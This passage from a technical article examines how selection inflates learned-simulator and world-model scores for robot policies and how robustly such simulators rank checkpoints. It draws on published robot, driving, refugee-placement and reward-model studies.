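In the running example, the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so the top score averages 60 + 1.87 × 9.9, or 78.5%. The winner's 18.5-point lead over the group average splits in proportion to the three variances, which are 25 for skill, 25 for simulator error and 48 for rollout noise. Skill accounts for 4.7 points, simulator error for another 4.7 and rollout noise for 9.1. The winner's true success rate is therefore 64.7%, and the inflation is 13.8 points.

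With unlimited rollouts, σ² falls to zero and the inflation approaches

limit = σ_M² / √(τ² + σ_M²) × c_N

which is 6.6 points in the example.

| Rollouts per checkpoint | Top score | Winner's true success rate | Inflation from rollout noise | Inflation from simulator error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.5% | 64.7% | 9.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 74.7% | 65.9% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 73.5% | 66.4% | 0.6 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
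| Unlimited | 73.2% | 66.6% | 0 | 6.6 | 2.7 |

The part of the winner's overestimate due to simulator error grows as the noise shrinks, because the choice of winner then depends more on both skill and simulator error. Error bars computed from the rollouts do not reflect this bias. At 1,000 rollouts, the standard error of the winner's score is about 1.4 points, but the score is about 7 points too high.

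At 96 rollouts per checkpoint, the rollout noise is also 5 points, and with more rollouts the simulator error is larger than the noise. Unlimited rollouts in this simulator would therefore rank the checkpoints only as well as 96 real attempts each, since real attempts have noise but no simulator error. The 50 simulated rollouts rank them about as well as 33 real attempts would.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed 5 points of simulator error. The limit would be 1.4 points if σ_M were 2 and 16.7 if it were 10. The limit also rises with the number of candidates, to 8.9 points for 100 checkpoints and 11.5 for 1,000. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026), which studies models that screen candidate materials and designs in place of experiments, calls this growth a "selection tax".

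A better simulator would lower σ_M, but probably not to zero. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a paper from Google Research, assumes that no amount of data or model size makes a learned simulator a perfect copy of reality.

### Equal offsets and policy-specific errors

Since only differences in simulator error affect the ranking, those differences also limit the regret. With unlimited rollouts, the winner *w* scores at least as high as the truly best policy *b*, so T_w + M_w ≥ T_b + M_b. Rearranging gives

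regret = T_b − T_w ≤ M_w − M_b

Ariq and Ahmad derive the same bound for policies that collect rewards over time. The bound is zero if all policies share the same error. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) gives a practical example of a shared error. Its learned model of a power-grid network overcounts by about 3% for every candidate, but this does not harm the search for good algorithms.

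The share of the error that cancels varies by task. Ariq and Ahmad divided the difference between two policies' average errors by the sum of the errors' sizes. For pairs of checkpoints from the same training run, this ratio was 0.11 on the walking task, so most of the error was shared, but 0.67 on the running task. The near-zero correlations they found between policies' errors were for single attempts, not averages. On the walking task, the learned model reversed the order of 4.4% of same-run pairs and 19.1% of pairs from runs with different seeds. On the running task, errors canceled no more for same-run pairs than for pairs from different runs, so a developer can't assume that errors cancel just because the candidates come from one run.

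Sometimes the error depends on how good the policy is. The baseline world model in *PrimeSim* underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, and the baseline world models in *GroundedDream* (2026) overrated weak checkpoints most. Both patterns narrow the gaps between scores. If a simulator halved every true difference in the running example and made no other error, it would still order the checkpoints correctly with unlimited rollouts. With only 50 rollouts each, the same noise would hide more of the halved differences, and regret would rise from 3.9 to 6.2 points.

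Extra rollouts don't help when the simulator reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it does this. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, a simulator that does not give them all the same value and gets their order wrong at all must reverse at least one pair, so its errors cannot all be ties between unequal policies. With a finite list, an imperfect simulator may order every policy correctly, but the paper found no general condition that guarantees such a simulator exists.

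### False gains in data-driven decisions

The same problem arises in other fields. An organization fits a model to past data, uses it to find a better way of making decisions, and then uses a model to estimate the improvement, because nobody has observed the outcomes of the new decisions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how common this practice is and whether the usual arguments for it are valid.

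They searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal for such work, and got 875 results. They used a language model to narrow these to 111 based on titles and abstracts, then read those in full. They kept 55 papers that fitted a model to data, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. All but two estimated the improvement with a model. Of those 53, 35 used exactly the model that had chosen the decisions, and only five attempted any correction. The survey covers one journal and favors papers that advertise their gains, so it doesn't give a rate for the whole field. It shows that these papers were exposed to the bias but doesn't measure the bias in any of them.

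Many of the papers offered no justification. Bastani and colleagues group the defenses of the method into four:

- The model is accurate on held-out data, stable when refitted, and well calibrated, so that outcomes given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Accuracy was the most popular defense, with 25 papers.
- The past data came from random assignment. None of the 53 papers had data from a randomized trial.
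- The model family is flexible enough to contain the true relationship.
- One part of the data trains the model that chooses the policy, and a separate part trains the model that evaluates it. This is called sample splitting, and four papers did it.

Even with both safeguards, fitted models can make errors that recur when refitted on new data. Fitting a suitable model to random data should prevent systematic error, and using separate data should keep the evaluation from repeating the lucky errors that guided the choice. Yet Bastani and colleagues construct two examples in which recurring errors create a large false gain.

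**The model can have the wrong shape.** The paper's first example has a single setting between 0 and 1, which could be a gripper's force as a fraction of its maximum. Suppose the success rate rises in a straight line to 80% at a force of 0.98, then drops to zero at full force, where the gripper crushes the object. A developer collects unlimited data at random forces and fits a straight line through zero. By the paper's formulas, the line has a typical error of only 6.5 points and explains 92% of the variation in success. But its highest prediction is 79.2% at full force, where the true rate is zero. Sample splitting does not help, because a second line fitted to fresh data would be identical and a straight line cannot represent the drop.

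Ma and Zhao prove a more general result: a model can meet any standard of fit short of perfection and still rank the worst candidate first. An error in a small region barely changes measures of average fit, but optimization can lead straight to it.

**Regularization.** A flexible family of models can include the true one, but with limited data it would also fit the noise. Developers prevent this with regularization, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero unless the data clearly support them. In the second example, there are two cities, A and B, and nearly all past refugees went to B. Some trait, such as years of schooling, raises a refugee's outcome by *b* per standard deviation in either city. Since almost nobody went to A, the data can't show whether the trait helps in both cities or only in B.

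Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, splits the effect into *b*/2 for the trait in general and *b*/2 for the trait in B, because this gives a smaller sum of squares than a single coefficient of *b*. The fitted model then predicts that people with low values of the trait would do better in A. The optimizer assigns them to A, and the model predicts an average gain of 0.20*b*, although the true gain is zero. New data would have the same shortage of people in A, so a second model would predict nearly the same gain.

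This example meets all four conditions, though the proof relies on city A becoming rarer as the data set grows. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that when the model family is right, the false gain disappears with enough data. But a developer with limited data can't tell from accuracy or stability whether they have enough.

### The refugee simulation

Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of a US refugee placement system to test a realistic case. Bansak and colleagues (2018) and Ahani and colleagues (2021) had estimated that assigning refugees by algorithm would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

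In the artificial version, a refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal effect and a location effect, so no location suits one person better than another. Every location also fills to capacity. Reassigning people can therefore change who gets a job but not the expected number of jobs, so the true gain of any assignment is zero. In each of 250 runs, the researchers used prediction models trained on 33,000 past placements to evaluate an optimized assignment of 1,000 refugees to 43 locations.

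With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model Bansak and colleagues had used, the reported gain was about 60%. Starting from the 34% employment rate in the 2018 study's test data, that would be a rise to 54%, all of it false. Penalized logistic regression and a version of random forests gave moderate false gains. The researchers warn against ranking the methods by these results, because those two did worse than boosted trees under other simulation settings.

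They also tried evaluating each assignment with models trained on resampled data, as Ahani and colleagues had done. This reduced the false gain for boosted trees but left it large. It didn't help with logistic regression, because the refitted models kept making the same mistakes. Resampling removed most of the bias for random forests, although the researchers saw sizable errors in both directions in other set-ups.

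Inverse probability weighting, an unbiased alternative, counts only the refugees whose past placement matches the new assignment and gives more weight to placements that were unlikely. With 43 locations, few refugees matched, so the estimates varied too widely to confirm or refute a gain. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" regime, where there is enough data for a model to look trustworthy but not enough to check its results without relying on the model. A robotics team with thousands of recorded demonstrations but only a dozen real trials per policy is in a similar position.

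The simulation shows that the method can produce an estimate of a large gain where none exists, but not that the published placement systems fail. After receiving the critique, Bansak and colleagues developed estimates that don't rely on a predictive model, to establish the gains more rigorously.

### What applies to a fixed list of policies

Bastani and colleagues write that the winner's curse is easier to correct when choosing among a finite set of policies, because their evaluations are typically unbiased. That holds for a product test on real customers or for real robot trials, but a learned simulator can overrate a policy however short the list is. Generating more data with the same simulator does not remove its systematic errors. If the developer re-ran the winning checkpoint on new simulated scenes, the 9.1 points of inflation from rollout noise would disappear on average, but the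 4.7 points from simulator error would remain.

Good predictions on recorded data are also weak evidence about a policy that behaves differently from the recordings. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator for a four-legged robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed in a separate physics simulation.

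The size of the false gain does not carry over to choosing among finished checkpoints. The refugee algorithm chooses separately for each person, so it can select for favorable model errors 1,000 times. If all locations are equally good, there are no capacity limits, and the model's errors are independent across people and locations with standard deviation σ, choosing the best-looking of 43 locations for each person inflates the predicted average outcome by about 2.2σ. Choosing the best-looking of 20 ready-made assignments inflates it by only 1.87σ/√1,000, or 0.06σ, because the errors in each assignment are averaged over 1,000 people before the choice is made. Choosing among 20 finished checkpoints is like the second case, except that errors that follow one policy from scene to scene don't average out.

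Training a policy inside the simulator is closer to the first situation, because training can adjust every action to the simulator's errors. Wang and colleagues note that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them. Ariq and Ahmad tested this by training ten policies per task for another 500 steps against a frozen learned model. Average real performance fell on both tasks. Average predicted performance fell too, so the policies had not simply learned to earn high scores from the model's errors. But the predicted drop was smaller than the real one. One running policy's real return fell from 329 to 150 while its predicted return stayed at about 372.

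### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

In the running example, testing more checkpoints still helps despite simulator error, raising the winner's true success rate from 64.7% with 20 checkpoints to 66.3% with 100 and 68.2% with 1,000. Whether this holds in general depends on how often very large errors occur and which policies have them.

Much of the research on this question concerns best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a second model, the reward model, scores them and picks one. The answers play the part of the policies, and the reward model that of the simulator. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as N grows. Since human ratings are expensive, they treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Picking answers with a small model at first improved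 their true score, and then, as N increased further, made it worse. They fitted the true score with the curve

true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000.

They also pointed out that independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, so some other kind of error had to be present. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. With exponential tails, selecting harder eventually stops helping. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, selecting harder becomes harmful.

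Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the most complete account. They sort candidates by score and let Q(u) be the average true quality of those at quantile *u*, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. The winner of N candidates has an expected true quality of

V_N = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

over *u* from 0 to 1. The weight N u^(N−1) moves towards the top as N grows. Half the time, the winner of 20 comes from the top 3.4% of the score distribution, and the winner of 100 from the top 0.7%. If Q rises all the way, a larger pool can never hurt. The expected quality can fall only if Q turns down somewhere, so that some candidates with higher scores are truly worse than others with lower ones.

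Whether Q starts to fall depends on what a very high score indicates. The score could come from a good policy with a moderate error, or from a policy ten points worse with an error ten points larger. The table compares how likely these two errors are under three distributions. The normal and Laplace distributions both have a standard deviation of 5 points, but the Laplace has exponential tails. In the power law, the density falls with the fourth power of the error.

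| Errors compared | Normal: smaller error more likely by | Laplace | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 points | 403 times | 17 times | 16 times |
| 20 and 30 points | 22,000 times | 17 times | 5.1 times |
| 50 and 60 points | 3.6 billion times | 17 times | 2.1 times |

With normal error, a higher score is stronger evidence of a better policy, so the winner's expected quality keeps improving as its score rises. With Laplace error, the evidence stays equally strong as the score rises, and the winner's expected quality levels off above the group average. With power-law error, the evidence weakens until an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the winner's expected quality returns to that of a randomly chosen candidate.

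Gui and colleagues prove that a larger pool never lowers the selected candidate's expected quality if the error is independent of true quality and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal, uniform and Laplace errors are all log-concave. For any error distribution that is not log-concave, they show that a higher score can indicate lower quality for some mix of good and bad candidates.

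Whether the simulator's error is independent of a policy's true success rate matters as much as the error's tail. If the error is larger for worse policies, even normal error can make selection worse than a random pick. Suppose ten policies truly succeed 65% of the time and the simulator's error on them has a standard deviation of 3 points, while ten others succeed 55% of the time and have an error with a standard deviation of 12 points. With unlimited rollouts, the highest score averages 69.6% among the good policies and 73.5% among the bad ones. This resembles the earlier problem of unequal numbers of rollouts, but here more rollouts can't even out the errors. The pattern is plausible for robots because a clumsy policy may push objects into positions that the simulator's training data never covered.

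Gui and colleagues found that harmful selection was uncommon on real language-model data. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, correctness was highest when choosing between two answers and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, correctness fell as soon as there was a choice, and was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower by 32 answers.

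### Policies that succeed only in the simulator

Success rates lie between 0% and 100%, so their errors can't be arbitrarily large. The nearest equivalent to an extreme error is a policy that triggers a flaw in the world model or the judge, scores close to 100% and mostly fails in reality. Singh's simulators show how such a flaw can arise. Part of the simulator predicts when an episode ends in a fall, but the released recording of the robot contains no falls, so a network trained only on that recording has no examples to learn from. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch on the recording produced policies that fell or stood still in the physics simulation.

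If 1% of candidates trigger a false-success flaw, the chance that a pool of N independent candidates contains at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.99^N. For a pool of 100, this is 63%.

To see how such a flaw affects which policy is chosen, we can add it to the running example and assume that affected policies truly succeed 20% of the time but always get the top simulator score.

| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains a flawed policy | Winner's true success rate without the flaw | With the flaw |
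|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| 4 | 4% | 62.6% | 60.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 64.7% | 56.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 66.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 68.2% | 20.0% |

The best pool size is four. With 20 checkpoints, the developer would do better on average by picking one at random. Under these harsh assumptions, a flaw that affects one policy in a hundred is enough to make selection worse than a random choice.

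The usual way of validating a simulator would probably miss the flaw. If researchers compare simulated and real results for eight policies, there is a 92% chance that none has it. They would need to test 299 randomly chosen policies on the robot for a 95% chance of including one that does. Ma and Zhao show that checking winners is much more efficient, because selection favors policies with errors that are rare in a random sample. With pools of 100, a developer could test only the winners of three separate pools and have a 95% chance of finding a flawed policy, but would first have to train and simulate 300 candidates.

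A flaw is less likely to appear in a pool of related candidates. If the 100 checkpoints came from 20 training runs, with five near-identical checkpoints per run, and the flaw affected either all five checkpoints from a run or none of them, the chance of having at least one flawed checkpoint would be 18% instead of 63%.

Gui and colleagues prove that however well selection works up to some pool size, the results can't rule out a flaw at the very top of the scores that would lead to a bad choice from a larger pool. For example, a flaw that affects one policy in 10,000 would appear in only 0.2% of pools of 20, but in nearly 10% of pools of 1,000.

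## Errors measured in robot and driving world models

The running example assumes that simulator error has a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers measure the actual error by running the same policies in a learned simulator and in a reference environment. The reference is usually a conventional physics simulator such as LIBERO or RoboTwin, because it is easy to run and can check from the objects' exact positions whether a task succeeded. Real robots serve as the reference less often. A world model that matched LIBERO perfectly would still have all of LIBERO's inaccuracies.

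### Failures that look like successes

Most robot training data shows successful demonstrations, so it contains few missed grasps and dropped objects. If a gripper closes beside a cup and then lifts, a world model trained on such data may show the cup rising with the gripper.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often such mistakes changed the outcome in *DreamTrue*. Four robot policies attempted 60 scenes each in RoboTwin, covering three tasks for a two-armed robot, and succeeded in 96 of the 240 episodes. The researchers then fed the recorded actions into their own world model, DreamTrue, and a published one, Ctrl-World. Human judges decided whether the task succeeded in each resulting video, without knowing which world model or policy was used.

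| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Mean absolute error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |

DreamTrue's last training stage used altered actions, including ones that miss the object, and penalized visible defects such as floating objects.

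The last two rows of the table compare success rates over 24 combinations of policy, task and surface texture, with ten episodes in each. If DreamTrue's 23 wrong outcomes fell at random across the combinations, the mean absolute error would be about 6.5 points, close to the measured 7.1. Ctrl-World's 39 wrong outcomes would give about 10 points, compared with the measured 12.9, so its errors may cluster in certain combinations, which could affect the ranking. The test also replayed fixed actions, so the policies did not respond to generated images. In a closed loop, if the world model wrongly shows a successful grasp, the policy will carry on to the next step, and the errors could grow.

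False successes and false failures together flatten the differences between policies. Suppose a world model turns a share *a* of failures into successes and a share *b* of successes into failures. Then

expected score = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true success rate

If *a* and *b* are the same for every policy, the ranking stays the same, but weak policies' measured success rates gain the most and the gaps shrink. With Ctrl-World's overall rates of 18% and 14%, a gap of ten points would shrink to about seven. Li and colleagues fitted the line 8.7% + 0.919 × the reference rate to Ctrl-World's results, which would shrink the same gap only to about nine points. Ctrl-World's error rates therefore probably differed between combinations, with more false successes or fewer false failures where the policies did well.

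*GroundedDream* found flattening in closed-loop tests, which ran checkpoints from 50 starting states per task in LIBERO and in three world models. Among the baselines, Ctrl-World and the team's own model before its final training stage overrated weak checkpoints most. For example, one checkpoint of the robot policy π0 turned on a stove in 42% of LIBERO trials. Its success rate was 58% in the team's model before the final stage, 50% in that model after it, and 54% in Ctrl-World.

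Scores can also change too little when the scene changes. *GroundedDream* tested one fixed policy with a bowl placed outside the range of positions in the world model's training data. On one task, the policy's success rate in LIBERO fell from 68% (17 of 25 attempts) to 0%. The team's earlier model predicted a fall from 60% to 36%, and the finished model predicted a fall from 64% to 4%.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models for the same weakness. They searched RoboTwin for pairs of similar scenes, such as a bottle at two angles, between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. After choosing 60 pairs, they measured the differences again with fresh random seeds so that the winner's curse wouldn't inflate them. Of the models' 420 predictions of these differences, 400 were too small. In one pair, turning the bottle by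 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of only 20 points, and four predicted an improvement. A simulator with this weakness may give nearly the same score to a checkpoint that can handle the turned bottle and one that can't.

### Actions designed to fail

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) altered successful robot actions in six ways that should cause a failure, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. It scored 12 world-model configurations by the percentage of cases in which the predicted video showed the failure.

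Six of the configurations take motor commands, which is what a robot policy outputs, and they scored between 12.8 and 48.7. The other six take written instructions and scored between 30.8 and 87.2, but their instructions described the mistake. The video model Wan 2.1 scored highest. In a pilot study, human raters found only 6.9% of its videos of altered actions physically plausible, so it may have shown few successes because it showed few recognizable outcomes of any kind.

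Training on more successful demonstrations made the problem worse. It raised one model's task completion on normal actions from 14% to 92% but lowered its failure-preservation score from 48.7 to 23.1.

Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered actions would fail, without executing them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) executed actions altered in the same ways, at several levels of severity. In their main LIBERO test, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Some of the optimism reported in *MiraBench* may therefore be correct prediction, depending on how severe its alterations were.

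Xu and colleagues then examined the 484 failed sequences. They tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a value that should be higher for actions likely to succeed. It gave 79% of the failures a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.601 for failing actions and 0.603 for successful ones, so the values were almost useless for predicting the outcome.

The researchers retrained the model on altered actions with known outcomes, 242 failures and 580 successes. Across four training runs, the share of failures with a high value fell to between 30% and 43%. In the best run, the average values moved apart to 0.300 for failures and 0.582 for successes.

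Lower values alone would not have helped. On a set of longer tasks, the original model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave a low value to 99.7% of successes, so its values were no better at separating good actions from bad.

The same team tested Ctrl-World on a physical robot arm, using 30 failed attempts to pick up and place a cup. When the model was trained only on successful demonstrations, its predicted image was closer to the real success than to the real failure in 27 of the 30. Retraining with failures cut this to 10.

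An error of this size would make ranking very hard. If a world model turned 80% of every policy's failures into successes and made no other mistakes, policies with true success rates of 60% and 70% would score 92% and 94%. With 50 rollouts each, the noise in either score would be larger than the two-point gap. But these tests use deliberately spoiled actions, and neither study ranks policies. In Li and colleagues' test, Ctrl-World's false-success rate on the ordinary failures of working policies was 18%.

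### Strong policies that score too low

World models do not always overrate policies. *PrimeSim* ran each of its eight policies for 300 episodes in LIBERO, in its own world model, and in a comparison model, a public video generator fine-tuned on LIBERO recordings. The comparison model underrated the three strongest policies and ranked them in the wrong order.

| Success rate in LIBERO | Score in the comparison model | Error |
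|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | 66.7% | −18.3 points |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | −12.7 points |
| 79.0% | 67.0% | −12.0 points |

A developer choosing among these three would pick the second-best policy, losing three points of success rate, and would expect it to do much worse than it does. Inflation is negative here because the simulator underrates all three policies, by 14.3 points on average. Selection still favored a policy that the simulator underrates by less than that average.

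The comparison model's correlation with LIBERO was 0.91 over all eight policies, but the model gave the best policy the lowest score of the top three.

### Errors made by the judge

Even when a video is perfect, the judge that labels it a success or failure can be wrong. *GroundedDream* tested its automatic judge on 500 videos from LIBERO itself, where the true outcomes were known. The judge labeled 24 of 224 failures as successes and 8 of 276 successes as failures. It was right 93.6% of the time and overstated the success rate by 3.2 points.

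The flattening formula also applies to judges. With these error rates, a policy that truly succeeds 20% of the time would score about 28%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 88%. The judge's errors alone would narrow the gap between them from 70 points to about 60.

*SimAudit*, a study of errors in simulated evaluation, reports judge errors on up to 9.1% of a policy's rollouts. If most of the judge's errors on one policy were in its favor and the judge made few errors on another, those errors alone could move the two policies' scores several points apart, which is as large as the spread in the running example.

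The rule for combining verdicts on different parts of a video can add bias. *PrimeSim* checks every generated frame with an image classifier and counts the episode as a success if any frame passes, so each extra frame adds another chance of a false success. If the classifier wrongly passed one frame in a thousand, independently, 18% of failed episodes with 200 frames would count as successes. Errors are not independent in practice because neighboring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, and *PrimeSim*'s scores show no sign of a large upward bias. *GroundedDream* reduces the risk by averaging the two highest-scoring stretches of video.

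Automatic measures can also exaggerate a world model's optimism. Xu and colleagues asked three people to judge the videos predicted for the first 15 failed cup attempts. Before any retraining with failures, the image comparison classed 13 predictions as successes, but a majority of the judges saw success in only 8. After retraining, the image comparison classed 6 as successes, and a majority of the judges saw success in none.

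### Correlations close to 1

Several studies report very close agreement. *PrimeSim*'s own world model ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO, a match that a random ordering would produce once in 40,320 tries. The correlation was 0.99, and the gaps averaged 2.8 points, with a maximum of 7.0. Two independent sets of 300 rollouts would differ by about 3 points by chance, so the simulator error on these tasks is probably below the running example's 5 points.

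Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.989 for eight policies in *RoboWorld*. Zhang and colleagues cite this correlation as evidence of agreement with real-world performance. *HF-WM*, another robot world model, has a correlation of 0.983 for six policies.

These are strong results, but from few policies. A standard way to find the uncertainty of a correlation is Fisher's transformation:

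z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.983 and six policies, Fisher's z is 2.38 and its standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for z is 1.25 to 3.51, which converts to correlations of 0.85 to 0.998. For *RoboWorld*'s eight policies, the interval is 0.94 to 0.998. Both calculations treat the policies as a random sample from a bell-shaped population, which hand-picked policies are not.

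There is less evidence of this kind for driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* checks its ranking of six versions of a driving policy against road tests. Road tests are a more demanding reference than another simulator, but with only six versions, the uncertainty is as wide as it is with six robot policies.

The largest comparison covers 83 driving planners, the programs that choose a car's path. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) reconstruct recorded streets in three dimensions and render extra camera views before the test begins, instead of using a learned video world model. Their scores explained 80% of the variance in the results of a conventional closed-loop simulation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.89. With 83 planners, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.84 to 0.93. The six-policy correlation of 0.983 is much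 higher, but the lower end of its interval is almost the same.

### Ranking similar checkpoints

As the running example showed, the same simulator gives a higher correlation when the policies vary more. If score errors have a standard deviation *e* and the policies' true success rates have a spread τ, then

r = τ / √(τ² + e²)

Correlation drops within a narrower group, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If *PrimeSim*'s eight policies were evenly spaced from weakest to strongest, their spread would be about 20 points, four times that of the 20 checkpoints in the running example.

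Solving the formula for *e* gives the error implied by a published correlation, which can then be applied to a narrower group of policies. The next table assumes that the published policies had a spread of 20 points, and applies the same errors to 20 checkpoints with a spread of 5. The first row uses the lower end of the range for six policies with r = 0.983, and the third uses the central value. The second row uses the lower end for *RoboWorld*, and the last uses the upper end for both.

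| Correlation among varied policies | Implied error (standard deviation) | Correlation among similar checkpoints | Winner's inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 12.4 points | 0.37 | 21.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 0.94 | 7.3 points | 0.57 | 11.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.983 | 3.7 points | 0.80 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.998 | 1.3 points | 0.97 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

A correlation of 0.983 from six policies is therefore compatible with anything from almost no winner's curse to an inflation of more than 20 points. The calculation assumes that errors are equally large for all policies. It also counts noise in the reference results as simulator error, which makes the simulator look somewhat worse than it is. Similar checkpoints may share more of their error than unrelated policies do, which would make their ranking more accurate.

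Combining several tasks in one correlation widens the range in another way. If some tasks are much harder than others for every policy, a simulator that reproduces this will have a high correlation even if it can't rank the policies on any single task. Suppose that average success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the simulator reproduces this variation correctly, and the policies on each task differ as in the running example. The correlation is then 0.5 within each task but 0.92 when all combinations of task and policy are pooled. The increase doesn't help a developer choose a checkpoint, because it comes only from predicting which tasks are hard.

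Ctrl-World's results in three studies, all with conventional simulators as the reference, fit this pattern.

| Study | What the correlation covers | Ctrl-World's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 24 combinations of policy, task and texture in one plot | 0.86 |
| *GroundedDream*, π0 checkpoints | combinations of task and checkpoint in one plot | 0.89 |
| *GroundedDream*, π0.5 checkpoints | combinations of task and checkpoint in one plot | 0.68 |
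| Zhang and colleagues | five policies within each task, averaged over 20 tasks | 0.17 |

The studies also differ in their tasks, their judges and how they adapted Ctrl-World, so the change of method may not explain the whole difference.

Of these tests, Zhang and colleagues' most closely resembles a developer's problem. Three of its five policies are the same model, fine-tuned on all, half or a fifth of the data. Each policy had 50 rollouts per task in RoboTwin and 50 in each world model. The average within-task correlation with RoboTwin ranged from −0.307 to 0.597 across the seven world models. When the researchers ran RoboTwin a second time from the same scenes, the two sets of results correlated at 0.942, so chance variation in RoboTwin's results explains little of why the world models' correlations were lower.

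With five policies per task and 20 tasks, a world model with no ranking ability would score between about -0.2 and 0.2 by luck. Four of the seven world models fall within that range. The best, DW05, is clearly above it, though its score of 0.597 is probably a little inflated because it is the highest of seven noisy results.

Even DW05 was poor at predicting where in a task each policy fails. Its correlation was 0.052, compared with 0.903 for the repeated RoboTwin runs. A score can therefore be roughly right because different mistakes cancel, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel the same way for a new checkpoint.

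A high rank correlation does not guarantee finding the best candidate either. Kim and colleagues tested *RACE*, a method that ranks checkpoints without any rollouts, on groups of 12. It reached a rank correlation of 0.83 but picked the best checkpoint only 44% of the time, compared with 8% for a random pick. This is not surprising, because if scores and true success rates were both normally distributed, a method with that rank correlation would pick the best of 12 a little more than half the time. Rank correlation covers the whole list, and the few checkpoints at the top are often nearly equal. Missing the best one may then make little difference, so a developer also needs to know the regret, which is the gap in true success rate between the best checkpoint and the one picked.

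### Selection inside a world model

None of these studies measures how inflation in the winner's score changes as the pool of policies grows. Ariq and Ahmad varied the pool size, but they measured regret instead, and they used simple movement tasks without video.

*Pelican-Sim 1.0* provides the nearest direct test in a robot world model, reporting results for different numbers of candidate action sequences. Unlike a finished policy, an action sequence is chosen afresh in every scene, so selection has many more chances to exploit the model's errors, as in the refugee example. Xu and colleagues also used their retrained model to choose the best of several action sequences and found no statistically established benefit, even though the model had become much better at telling failures from successes.

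Training a policy inside a world model also applies selection pressure, and two studies checked the result against a physics simulator. *PrimeSim* trained a policy for 200 steps using only generated video and automatic verdicts. The policy's score rose from 60.1% to 71.9% in the world model, and its success rate rose from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO. The gain in the world model was therefore only 0.3 percentage points larger than the gain in LIBERO, and the final score was 1.3 points lower. This was a single short training run with a deliberately small budget.

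*GroundedDream* tested whether verdicts became less reliable during training. At three points, the researchers took 512 attempts from inside the world model and replayed their actions in LIBERO. They measured agreement with an F1 score averaged over successes and failures (100% means every verdict matches). The score rose from 70% at the start to 86% after 50 rounds. The policy had not learned to produce false successes faster than real ones, although the score also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, which changes as a policy improves.

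Training in the finished world model raised a physical two-armed robot's average success over four tasks from 31% to 51%, with 50 trials per task. Training in the earlier version raised it to 39%. *GroundedDream* does not compare these results with the policies' scores inside the world model, so they show a real gain but not how much the world model inflated the scores.

A direct test of the winner's curse would need many similar checkpoints with accurate reference results. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* aren't suitable because its world model ranked them perfectly, so the winner of any subgroup is its best policy. The inflation is that policy's own error, which is at most 7 points in either direction. With 20 checkpoints and 300 reference episodes each, researchers could draw groups of different sizes and record how far each winner's world-model score exceeds its reference result. A physics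 simulator could run those 6,000 episodes without supervision. On a real robot, they would take 240 hours of human work at the pace of the OpenVLA evaluation.

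## Selection bias measured in hyperparameter tuning and checkpoint choice

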